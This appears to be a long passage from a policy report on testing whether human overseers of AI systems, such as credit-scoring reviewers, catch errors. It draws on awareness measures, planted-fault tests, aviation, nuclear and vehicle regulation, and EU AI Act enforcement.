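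Keeping reviewers better informed may not help them catch more faults. Bakdash and colleagues warn that changes which improve awareness may not improve performance by a meaningful amount. Even if the correlation of 0.26 were entirely causal, raising awareness by a full standard deviation would improve performance by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a related result for AI. People who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer found errors faster with a new interface and were more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. So a provider could use SAGAT to find out which screen keeps reviewers better informed, but would then need planted faults to test whether that screen increases d′.

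### People who supervise AI

Most of the tools in *Measuring Situation Awareness* come from health care, aviation and driving, and we don't know whether the correlations between awareness scores and performance hold for people who check an AI system's output. An experiment could test this by giving the same overseers both awareness probes and planted AI errors, then checking whether those who score higher on the probes also catch more errors. A study that the FAA published in 1999 used this method with air traffic control instructors. They handled simulated traffic while researchers applied self-ratings, SAGAT and SPAM, and recorded whether the instructors detected errors built into the scenarios. There seems to be no published equivalent for overseers of current AI systems.

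*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), on people who work with groups of robots, found a correlation of −0.61 between SAGAT scores and a task measure, which it interprets as better performance with better awareness. That link is about as strong as the pooled evidence makes plausible, but the task was not to find faults in an AI system's recommendations. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* put SAGAT questions to 100 people online about replays of real drives in Las Vegas. The bank could similarly pause a recording of last week's queue and ask questions about it, instead of building a simulator. However, people who watch a recording have nothing to override, so their answers reveal little about whether they would have acted.

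The most informative experiment measured error detection alongside confidence, eye movements and heart activity, though it used no SAGAT-type probes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

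The physiological signals did not distinguish the tasks where people fixed the hidden defect from those where they missed it. Overall, people moved their gaze less often in the tasks where they fixed the defect. But the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other moved their gaze more often in the task where they fixed it. A bank that set the same eye-movement threshold for everyone might therefore pass and fail the wrong people.

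Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. On a five-point scale, those 16 participants rated themselves on average 0.93 points more thorough in the task where they had fixed the defect. But people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. The credit reviewer might use such a rating to notice her own bad days, but the bank couldn't use it to compare her with a colleague.

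Dissanayake and colleagues also worked out at what point each of the 43 failures occurred. In 29 cases, participants did only the compulsory check or a generic one, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five, they tested for a plausible but different problem. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero, but participants had to think of trying it.

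In 34 of the 43 failures, people lacked the relevant evidence because they had not looked for it. A SAGAT question would have shown that they lacked it and might have prompted the missing check, but it would not have shown that they needed practice in choosing tests. In Endsley's terms, the weakness was in situation assessment, which the score does not measure.

Self-rated skill predicted detection about as well as awareness scores usually predict performance. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. The correlation between self-rated skill and success was 0.34, though with so few participants the true figure could be well above or below that. But a bank that wants a quick indication of who will catch faults should at least check whether an awareness test does better than asking about experience.

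The experiment also gives reason to doubt pass marks based on planted faults. Participants fixed the defect in 8 per cent of cases in one task and 75 per cent in another, a difference the researchers had not noticed when they piloted the tasks. A reviewer's result could depend more on which faults she was given than on how good she is. Attention also seemed to change quickly. Right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the finding is tentative. If it holds up, an annual certificate would describe a level of attention that can change from one file to the next.

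### Agents that outrun their overseers

Those participants had one piece of code in front of them and as much time as they wanted, whereas AI agents can carry out long series of actions, and many can run at once. For now, people often intervene early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. Small differences between systems can greatly change how much work the overseer must review. In another study cited there, two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed human review of 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of their work to reach the same reliability.

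Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with 50 agents that fetch payslips, query databases, write to applicants and decide on small loans. Each agent takes 30 steps per application and finishes one every two minutes. Together they complete 1,500 applications an hour and take more than 12 steps a second. If the bank froze the screen and asked the reviewer what the last agent had decided, neither she nor anyone else in her place would know. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. With the 50 agents, a reviewer could be aware of hardly any individual actions to begin with, so a low score would be evidence about how the bank had set up the work.

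*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which examined 695 documented incidents, supports this interpretation. It concludes that how an organisation deploys an agent, not just the model, determines what users can know, see, stop and undo when the agent fails. An awareness score from one set-up would therefore be poor evidence about another, even if both used the same model.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. They argue that approving each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and that reviewing only overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible too late. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She can't read everything it sends, but she can decide beforehand how it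 should treat students, journalists and confidential results.

In anticipatory oversight, the overseer first writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, a set of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions. The agent then acts within the agenda and hands a matter to a person when an escalation condition applies. Afterwards, the overseer inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda. At the bank, one rule might be that an agent may never decline an application because a field is empty, and another that all agents must stop if the decline rate in any ten minutes is double the usual one. The second rule would probably catch the failed payroll feed faster than a person could.

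The overseer would still need knowledge, but of a different kind. Before the agents start, the bank could give her twenty invented applications, ask her what the agents will do with each under the rules she has written, and then run the agents to check her answers. This resembles a level 3 question but needs no freeze. The bank could also plant violations in the logs to test whether she finds them. An escalation is a natural pause, so the bank could ask her two or three questions then without interrupting anything. Her answers would be useful because she has not been following the case and has to work out quickly what is going on. Nobody has yet shown that scores on such tests predict good oversight, so a pass mark based on them would have even less support than one based on SAGAT.

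Baum and colleagues offer their proposal as a complement to intervention during operation, and they acknowledge that an agenda can create an illusion of control. Rules, like planted faults, cover only the problems somebody anticipated. If an update makes the agents misjudge part-time workers without changing the overall rate of declines, it will not meet any escalation condition, and the reviewer may learn of the problem only from the logs. The agents process 12,000 applications in an eight-hour day, so the interval between inspections matters as much as the reviewer's skill. The bank can set that interval according to how many wrong decisions it could reverse.

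## How aviation, nuclear and vehicle regulators use operator awareness

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars already include operator awareness or attention in their rules, although nobody has found a good pass mark for it. Aviation authorities examine the cockpit, the US nuclear regulator reviews tests of crews in simulated control rooms, and European law requires new cars to track where the driver is looking. None of these rules uses an awareness score to certify a person.

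### The cockpit: feedback on the crew's own actions

The US and European rules on cockpit equipment for large aeroplanes are both numbered 25.1302 and share most of their wording. The US rule, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, as of 6 August 2026), requires applicants for approval to show that qualified crew members trained in using the equipment can safely do their tasks with it. Controls and displays must enable "flightcrew awareness, if awareness is required for safe operation", of how the crew's actions affect the aeroplane or its systems.

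This covers much less than situation awareness, since it leaves out the weather and other traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains its version of the clause in the guidance that follows *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Pilots should be able to see what state their actions have put the aeroplane in, so that they can detect and correct their own mistakes. At the credit desk, the clause would apply when the reviewer overrules a recommendation to decline. The screen should then show her whether the applicant will get an offer or the file has gone back into the queue for the system to decline again overnight.

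Other parts of 25.1302 come closer to Article 14. Equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. EASA wants the displays of automated systems to show clearly the system's current action, its goal and its next action. These points resemble Endsley's three levels, but EASA uses them to judge the display, whereas a researcher using SAGAT would question the pilot about them.

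To show compliance, the applicant first works out which crew tasks the equipment affects and how novel, complex and integrated the design is. It then agrees with the agency on the evidence, which must be more rigorous for features that are more novel, complex or integrated. For a window identical to one on an approved aeroplane, for example, a statement of similarity may be enough. For other features, the applicant may submit drawings, a written description or an engineering analysis. It can also run evaluations in a mock-up or simulator, generally without the agency present, or tests on equipment that matches the final design, with the agency watching.

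Neither the rule nor this list of evidence calls for an awareness score. An applicant could include SAGAT in a simulator evaluation, but little in the guidance suggests that a score would settle the matter. If the applicant claims that a new display will "enhance situation awareness", EASA expects an explanation of how, because very different displays enhance it in different ways. EASA also considers it unfeasible to set a limit on how often crews may make errors in an evaluation. If nobody makes an error, the scenarios may have been too simple, as was probably the case in the table-top flights where every crew landed safely. Errors may mean that the design needs changing, but they may also result from unrealistically hard scenarios or too little training.

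EASA's advice on training would help the bank more than a score would. Authorities used to accept some designs that were known to contribute to errors, on the grounds that training or procedures would compensate. EASA now considers this often inappropriate. By the same reasoning, a provider whose screen shows missing income as zero could not justify that design by pointing to a training slide that warns reviewers about zeros.

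The other option is to remove misleading information from the display. EASA's example is a system that removes the pilot's steering guidance bars when the data behind them are wrong. A credit system could likewise withhold its score when the payroll feed fails. The reviewer would then have no score to accept, so she would not have to notice a suspicious zero.

### The control room: measures that decide and measures that explain

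The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and expects applicants to measure awareness. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually called NUREG-0711, is guidance on how NRC staff review the human factors work of companies that apply to build or operate a nuclear plant.

Its most demanding part is integrated system validation. The applicant first checks the displays and controls against the operators' tasks and design guidelines, and corrects significant faults. It then has crews work through failures and accidents, usually on a simulator, to test the equipment, software, procedures and people together. The people who run the validation must have had no part in the design. The crews should resemble those who will operate the plant, so the applicant should not choose crews known to perform well or people who took part in earlier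 evaluations.

In each scenario, the applicant measures plant performance, how well the operators carry out their tasks, their situation awareness and workload, and physical matters such as whether they can see the displays and reach the controls. The NRC defines situation awareness much as Endsley does but does not prescribe SAGAT or any minimum score.

The NRC requires the applicant to say whether each measure is pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is validated, while diagnostic measures help analysts understand how the crew performed and where errors came from. The applicant chooses the category, so awareness could be either. The applicant must resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted. After a poor diagnostic result, the applicant investigates and decides how serious the problem is, and it may leave some problems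 uncorrected if it can justify doing so.

Suppose the bank borrows this method and disconnects the payroll feed in a copy of its credit system. It tests the reviewer together with the screen, the stop procedure and a colleague from the database team. The pass/fail measure is the number of applicants who would be wrongly refused before somebody stops the queue, with a limit of five. The bank also asks the reviewer awareness questions and uses her answers to diagnose problems.

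If nine applicants are wrongly refused and her answers show that she didn't know the feed had failed, the bank should first examine the screen and the warning. If she did know, it should find out why she didn't stop the queue. She may have needed approval from her manager while he was in a meeting.

The more awkward result is when the arrangement passes even though the reviewer's awareness is poor. The database colleague notices the failure and stops the queue after two files, while the reviewer is still trying to work out why the applicants seem so poor. If awareness were a pass/fail measure, the bank would have to reject an arrangement that had just protected the applicants. If awareness were used as a diagnostic measure, the bank could learn from the reviewer's score that the arrangement depends on a colleague who may be away.

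An unreliable awareness score also does much less harm as a diagnostic tool than as a pass mark. A bank that misreads a diagnostic score may waste an afternoon looking for a fault in the screen, but an authority that uses the same score as a pass mark may certify someone who misses most faults. Awareness scores predict performance so weakly that only the first risk is acceptable.

An applicant who still wants to use awareness as a pass/fail measure has to state the criterion and its basis. The NRC lists four possible bases: a requirement derived from engineering analysis, a benchmark system, a norm drawn from many earlier systems, and expert judgement. An engineering analysis probably could not show that a credit reviewer needs to answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly, and no earlier credit desks have scores that could supply a norm. Experts could choose a figure, but they would be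 guessing. A benchmark is more realistic. The provider could promise that reviewers will be at least as well informed with the new screen as with the old one, and SAGAT is reasonably good at comparing two groups.

The NRC also asks applicants to describe each measure's construct validity and reliability, so an applicant couldn't report a score without addressing the dispute about what it measures. Related measures should agree, and if a questionnaire and an observer's rating of awareness differ, the applicant should find out why. An applicant who used both self-ratings and probes would probably have to explain a disagreement, because the two often fail to correlate.

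Even a faithful simulator differs from real operations. The NRC notes that participants may try to excel because they know someone is watching, and that a test may lack real conflicts between productivity and safety. It therefore wants applicants to document such limitations and allow a margin for more variable performance in practice. The bank's manager who counts files per hour creates this kind of conflict. If the bank leaves him out of the test, it should say so when it reports the result.

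### The car: gaze, hands and responses

A driver who did well in a test may not be paying attention today, so vehicle regulators require cars to monitor drivers for signs of inattention. Under EU law, advanced driver distraction warning systems became mandatory for new types of vehicle on 7 July 2024 and for all new vehicles in the categories covered on 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation.

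The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). The system tracks the driver's gaze and measures how long it stays in a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level. This zone takes in the driver's lap, where a phone might be, and much of the centre console. The time limit depends on speed:

| Speed | Longest look into the lower zone before a warning |
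|---|---|
| 20 km/h or more | 6 seconds |
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds |

Conditions that make the gaze harder to track can extend the limits by up to 1.5 seconds. Even without this extension, a car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h, and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. Looking away can therefore become dangerous before the limits are reached. They are a compromise between warning early and annoying drivers who are only adjusting the heating, and the rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms.

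By default, the zone excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and everything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. A driver can therefore stare out of the side window, or look straight ahead while thinking about something else, without triggering a warning. Manufacturers may add ways to detect the second kind of inattention, called cognitive distraction, but they don't have to.

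Authorities check the warning system before they approve the vehicle type. The spot check can use a single test driver, who by default wears no glasses or hat and has no facial hair. The driver looks at fixed points such as his knees, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. This shows whether the system recognises a downward gaze under favourable conditions, but not whether its warnings make drivers more attentive to traffic.

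In daily use, the system only warns the driver, with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and the warning may intensify until he looks up. He can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time he starts the car. The system must not identify him biometrically, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle forum considered a similar regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* describes as based on the EU rule.

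Cars that steer and brake for the driver need stricter rules, because the driver has less to do and is more likely to stop paying attention. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and brake but leave the driver responsible. The 2024 text, since amended, requires the system to keep the driver engaged. Manufacturers must also prevent overreliance and ensure "mode awareness", meaning that the driver knows what the system is currently doing.

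That last duty is close to Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias. The manufacturer demonstrates compliance by meeting the regulation's detailed requirements for the interface, including those on monitoring and warning the driver, and does not have to measure the driver's awareness or reliance. Regulators could set similar interface requirements under Article 14(4)(b), for example by requiring the credit screen to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has opened the file.

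Regulation 171 also bars the system from starting a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, if it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning him about it. If he does not respond as the warnings escalate, the system treats him as unavailable and brings the car to a safe stop.

Regulators are relying less on hands on the wheel as a signal that the driver is engaged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an adopted amendment that allows some systems to skip requests to put hands back on the wheel. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed rules that let a car start overtaking by itself on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which objects to the change. A further proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates to April, would let systems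 withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on roads resembling motorways. A system that doesn't require hands on the wheel has to infer engagement largely from the driver's eyes.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving within their limits. The driver must be available to take over when the system signals, but can be available without watching the road. The EU distraction rule allows for this by letting manufacturers have the distraction warning switch off automatically while another system does all the driving, provided that system has suitable driver monitoring of its own.

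### Whether eyes on the road mean attention

There is good reason to warn drivers who look down, because they will miss most of what happens on the road. A report for the European Commission on the distraction rule cites earlier findings that visual distraction, such as looking away to send a text, appears to be the most dangerous kind. Those findings are based on odds ratios, which compare the odds of a crash with and without the distraction.

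The reverse inference, from eyes on the road to attention, is much weaker. The best evidence comes from cockpits. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes an experiment by Sarter and colleagues with 20 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 scenario. The researchers put the autopilot into a mode in which the aeroplane would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing. An alarm for pilots who failed to look would have caught at most seven of the 16.

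Some of those nine may not have registered what they saw, while others may have read it correctly without understanding what it meant for the descent. Many pilots were surprised when the aeroplane failed to descend. Mumaw and Billman also cite research on pilots whose minds wander while their eyes stay on the instruments, and an experiment in which almost half the viewers of a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a pilot may notice a movement in peripheral vision without looking straight at it.

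A driver looking at a stopped lorry needs less specialist knowledge to understand it than a pilot looking at an autopilot mode, so the figure of nine in 16 can't be applied to drivers. It does show why gaze supports one of the two vehicle rules better than the other. The distraction warning reasonably treats a long look at the lap as a sign of inattention. Permitting hands-off overtaking because the system has not detected disengagement is harder to justify, since it treats the absence of a warning sign as evidence that the driver is engaged.

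The pilots' problem is more like the credit reviewer's than the driver's. The reviewer can easily see a zero in the income field, but she also has to know what the system does with it. Mumaw and Billman suggest that appropriate control actions may be the "gold standard" for evaluating attention and awareness, because a pilot who makes the right correction has probably seen and understood the problem. They would still ask the pilot afterwards whether he understood it. This supports testing the reviewer with both planted faults and awareness questions.

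### Which approach fits the credit desk

The rules differ in what the authority examines, and in how much happens when something goes wrong:

| Rule | What undergoes the test | What counts as evidence | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1302 | Cockpit equipment | Information, feedback and the means to intervene | The applicant has not shown compliance and must change the design or improve the evidence |
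| NUREG-0711 | The whole control room, with crews in a simulator | Plant and task performance, awareness and workload | The applicant resolves pass/fail problems before the design is accepted |
| EU distraction warning | The driver, in real time | The direction and duration of gaze | A warning |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | The driver, in real time | Signs of disengagement | No new manoeuvre and, if he stays unresponsive, a safe stop |

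The bank could adopt a rule like the ones for cars, because its software already records every click. It could warn the reviewer after she has accepted ten recommendations in a row in less than four seconds each. That would be a fairly clear sign that she was not doing the job, as a long look at the lap is for a driver. But speed is a poor measure of anything subtler, such as whether she has understood a file. She may rightly accept a simple file in six seconds, or leave a difficult one open for five minutes while she answers emails. The bank could not judge her understanding from her posture or eye movements either.

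The reviewer's click on "accept" is weak evidence too. It is like a driver's confirmation of a manoeuvre under Regulation 171, and she gives it all day long. The regulation does not rely on confirmation alone. Even after the driver confirms a manoeuvre proposed by the system, the system may not begin it if the path is obstructed or the reason for it has gone. A bank could apply the same principle by blocking any refusal based on an empty income field, whoever clicked "accept". It could also pause the queue when the reviewer stops responding to prompts. Pausing the queue would be much easier than stopping a car on a motorway, since the applicants would only have to wait.

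The NRC's approach gives much better evidence about whether oversight works, but it depends on a simulator. Nuclear operators have full-scale replicas of their control rooms. The credit desk has no replica, but the bank's simulated queue comes close because most of the reviewer's work already takes place on a screen. The bank can't easily reproduce the pressure of a real queue or complaints from applicants who phone in.

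The supervisor's workload is a further difficulty. There are few nuclear plants, but a financial supervisor may oversee hundreds of banks and could hardly examine a detailed test plan from each. The provider could instead run the main validation once, with reviewers from several banks, and publish the results for its screen and model. Each bank would then need to check only what differs on its own premises, such as its data feeds, working pace and procedure for stopping the queue.

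EASA demands more evidence for more novel designs, and doing the same for AI would reduce the burden further. A provider that changes the colour of a button could send a description. But a statement of similarity is less reassuring for an AI system than for a window, because a retrained model can make new kinds of mistake even if the screen looks the same. The provider should therefore repeat the test with planted faults after retraining, even if the reviewer sees no difference.

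The most sensible approach for the credit system would combine the cockpit rule's focus on the display with the NRC's separation of pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones. The arrangement would pass or fail based on the faults caught, or on the number of applicants harmed before someone intervenes. Awareness questions would help explain the failures and the passes that were due to luck.

Even this combination lacks an equivalent of pilot licensing. The cockpit rule is written for a qualified crew, and EASA relies on separate rules for licensing, training and operations to deal with errors that good design can't prevent. Nobody licenses credit reviewers, and Article 26(2) sets no test of competence. A provider can therefore show that trained reviewers do well with its screen, while the bank gives the job to a new employee without that training.

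## Whether a duty to make overseers aware can be enforced

Nobody licenses credit reviewers, so an authority that worries about over-reliance has to work with the duties in the AI Act. The most direct is Article 14(4)(b), which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examined whether anyone could enforce this duty. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law names a cognitive bias or requires anyone to make people aware of their own biases, so courts have no precedent to follow.

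### Two readings of "enabled"

Awareness is an inner state, but it may still be provable, since criminal courts regularly infer intent from what the accused did and knew. Deciding what the authority has to prove is harder.

On one reading, the provider only has to take measures that would enable a reviewer to be aware, so her actual state of mind is irrelevant. The provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and a reminder to the login screen, and an inspector would only check that both exist. This reading fits the words "are enabled" and seems fair to the provider, which can't stop a bank from overworking its reviewers.

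Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and Laux and Ruschemeier take this to make effectiveness the legal standard. They argue that the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the oversight measures worked. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14(4)(b), which covers awareness of automation bias, as a mere duty to inform people. They want it to require measures that make automation bias less likely.

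The Act's text supports Laux and Ruschemeier only in part. Point (b) mentions only awareness, and a lighter workload may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves complain that the Act limits the remedy unnecessarily, and they are unsure whether the legislature thought awareness was enough. "Effectively" also describes what overseers must be able to do, not what each of them achieves every day.

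A middle reading would give effect to both words. The provider would test its measures on reviewers from several banks and show that the measures work, but it would not guarantee every reviewer's state of mind. This would also make enforcement easier, because the authority could ask for the test results and would not have to prove what a particular reviewer was thinking. A provider without test results could not show that its measures were effective. No court has chosen between these readings, because the rules for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027.

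### Automation bias as evidence of a breach

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that if effectiveness is the standard, automation bias at the bank could itself be evidence that the provider or the bank failed in its duty. They add that a single decision will rarely show that bias occurred.

Suppose the system overlooks a nurse's night-shift pay and recommends declining her application, and the reviewer accepts the recommendation. The reviewer may have deferred to the system, or may have misread the payslip independently and would have declined the application anyway.

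To separate these explanations, the authority has to compare decisions made with and without the recommendation. The bank could mix old applications that the system wrongly recommended declining with ordinary ones, and show the recommendations to only some of the reviewers. Suppose reviewers wrongly decline 20 per cent of the affected applicants without the recommendation and 60 per cent with it. The gap of 40 percentage points measures how far the recommendation misleads them. If each figure comes from 50 independent decisions, the margin of error on the gap is about 18 points either way, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

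By these figures, about 20 of every 60 wrong refusals made with the recommendation would have happened without it. The odds that the recommendation caused the nurse's wrong refusal are therefore two to one, but nobody could have known that before the experiment.

Even a large gap does not prove a breach. Suppose reviewers working alone get 20 per cent of files wrong, and correct recommendations reduce this to 5 per cent. If the system is wrong about one file in a hundred, reviewers make about 5.6 mistakes per hundred files with it and 20 without it. Some over-reliance may be unavoidable with a useful system, and Article 14(4) requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". The authority's case would be stronger if it could identify a simple measure that narrows the gap, such as hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has opened the file.

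The gap doesn't show who caused it either. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes including tiredness, training, workload, screen design and the social environment, and the provider controls only some of these. The authority could repeat the comparison at eight files an hour instead of forty. If the gap shrank from 40 points to 10, the bank's targets would be the main cause. If it barely changed, the screen or the training would be a more likely cause.

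A provider might also admit that the reviewer was biased but argue that she knew she tended to defer to the system and did so anyway. Green's evidence that the bias can survive training makes this plausible. This defence fails if the point of awareness is to reduce bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier believe, but it might succeed if a court reads point (b) literally. An authority would therefore do well to rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) too.

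Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting an oversight process after the event would probably cost too much, and expect expert testimony instead. A psychologist could review what overseers were told about automation bias and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of their decisions. The EU's Court of Justice relies heavily on what the parties submit. In past cases where the science was uncertain, the Court considered the experts' credentials, their fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions, so it may matter who employs the psychologist.

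Their concern about cost is more convincing for a lawsuit over one refusal than for the supervision of a credit desk. The bank already has the old files and the screen, so a re-enactment would take a few days of its reviewers' time, which would cost little compared with a large fine. But it would test reviewers who may have become more careful since the complaint.

A standardised test of automation bias might be cheaper, but a court might give it little weight. Laux and Ruschemeier compare it with the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias. Psychologists still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour, which reduces its value as evidence. A lawyer could raise the same objection to an awareness score, given its average correlation of 0.26 with performance.

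All these methods require someone to know the right decision, which is again easier for missing pay than for discrimination. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider counts a process as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. Three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the process fails the test. The employer may still consider it fair, and one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's figure does not bind the overseer, because she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on statistics. If she accepts the list of candidates, an authority can hardly prove that she deferred to a wrong recommendation until someone has established that it was wrong.

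Evidence of this kind could also give the provider an incentive to make reviewers suspicious of the system, if only wrongly accepted recommendations count against the provider. Reviewers would then reverse more of the sound recommendations, which would harm the bank and its applicants. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency, known as algorithm aversion, so the authority would have to take care to count both kinds of mistake.

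### Who owes the duty and who can be fined

The provider's duty is explicit, because Article 16(a) requires it to ensure that its high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The deployer's duty depends on interpretation, because Article 26(2) requires competent, trained and supported overseers but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that deployers must still enable awareness as far as they control the causes of the bias. This makes sense, since a deployer such as a bank chooses the reviewers and sets their workload. But in practice the two duties overlap, and it remains unclear how an authority would tell which one had been breached.

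The bank is also the provider if it develops a scoring system and puts it into service under its own name. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), it can also become the provider by putting its brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A bank that used a general chatbot to score loan applicants could therefore have duties under Article 14 as well as Article 26.

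Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of either set of duties. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

An authority cannot fine an employed reviewer under this provision. The Act defines the deployer as the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, and she uses it under the bank's. A self-employed loan broker who bought a scoring system and reviewed its output himself would be a deployer, so an authority could fine him. Employees are exempt only from the Act's own fines, and an employer or a criminal court might still act against them.

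### What an outside certifier would see

The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, Article 43 has the provider do the assessment itself. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system match the documentation. It then declares that the system conforms and affixes the CE mark.

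The main exception in Annex III is biometrics, where the provider must sometimes use a notified body, an independent certifier designated by a member state. The provider of a credit system doesn't have to use one, though it could pay an outside certifier to examine the system.

That certifier would see the instructions for use, the provider's assessment of the oversight measures and any test results. It could try out the screen and the stop button. It would not see the bank's reviewers at work or the manager who counts their files, because the assessment takes place before the bank uses the system. An awareness score in the documentation would describe the people in the provider's test. The Act does not require a similar assessment of the bank, although the bank controls many causes of automation bias. An authority can investigate the bank later, but by then the reviewer will already be deciding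 on real applications.

### Checklists and experiments

Whoever makes the assessment needs a method. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests of whether overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and correct bad decisions. Three of their sample checklist items show the difference:

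| Checklist item | What the bank could show an auditor | What an experiment could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows about her tendency to overtrust the system | A signed training slide | How often she accepts wrong recommendations |
| Her training enables her to understand the system's limits | A certificate | Whether she checks self-employed applicants more carefully |
| She has a stop button | A screenshot | How many applicants receive a wrong decision before she presses it |

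The bank could collect everything in the middle column in an afternoon, but the experiments would take weeks and need people who know how to run user studies. It is unclear whether the bank should repeat the tests after every software update or change of staff, and the results might not apply to another bank. Langer and colleagues worry that such testing could overburden providers and deployers.

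They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist is more likely to wrongly indicate compliance than to give an unclear result. The bank has the slide, the certificate and the button, so the checklist would not prompt an experiment. A better trigger would be something the bank can't control through paperwork, such as a new model, a cluster of complaints or a reviewer who has not overruled the system for three months.

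Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". If the audit comes after the bank has chosen its arrangement, the bank can present that choice as the best available. It could argue that a single reviewer makes accountability clear, or that two reviewers provide a safeguard. To prevent this, the bank or provider would have to state before the test how many errors would count as failure.

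### The Spanish forced-error mode

Spain's AI supervisory agency gives the most specific official advice on this in its guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025), which was last revised in December 2025 and is not legally binding. For point (b), the guideline recommends training and a "forced error" mode.

In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people trust it too much. In one example, a smart insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a system for awarding social aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it. The credit reviewer would similarly have to spot the nurse's missing pay and enter the right income.

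The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and to train staff, then analyses the staff's responses. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a forced error in live use could lead to a real one. This restriction rules out planting faults in the live queue, even if the bank intercepts them before they reach a customer. It is sensible for an insulin pump, but at a credit desk, where a decision can wait an hour, it prevents the bank from using its best chance to see how reviewers behave on an ordinary day.

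AESIA lists this measure under "Awareness", but it is a seeded-fault test, which checks whether people catch planted errors without asking them what they were aware of. That is a sound way to test for automation bias. However, the guideline does not mention false alarms or specify how many errors to include or how many a person may miss, so a bank could run the mode with three obvious errors and report a perfect result.

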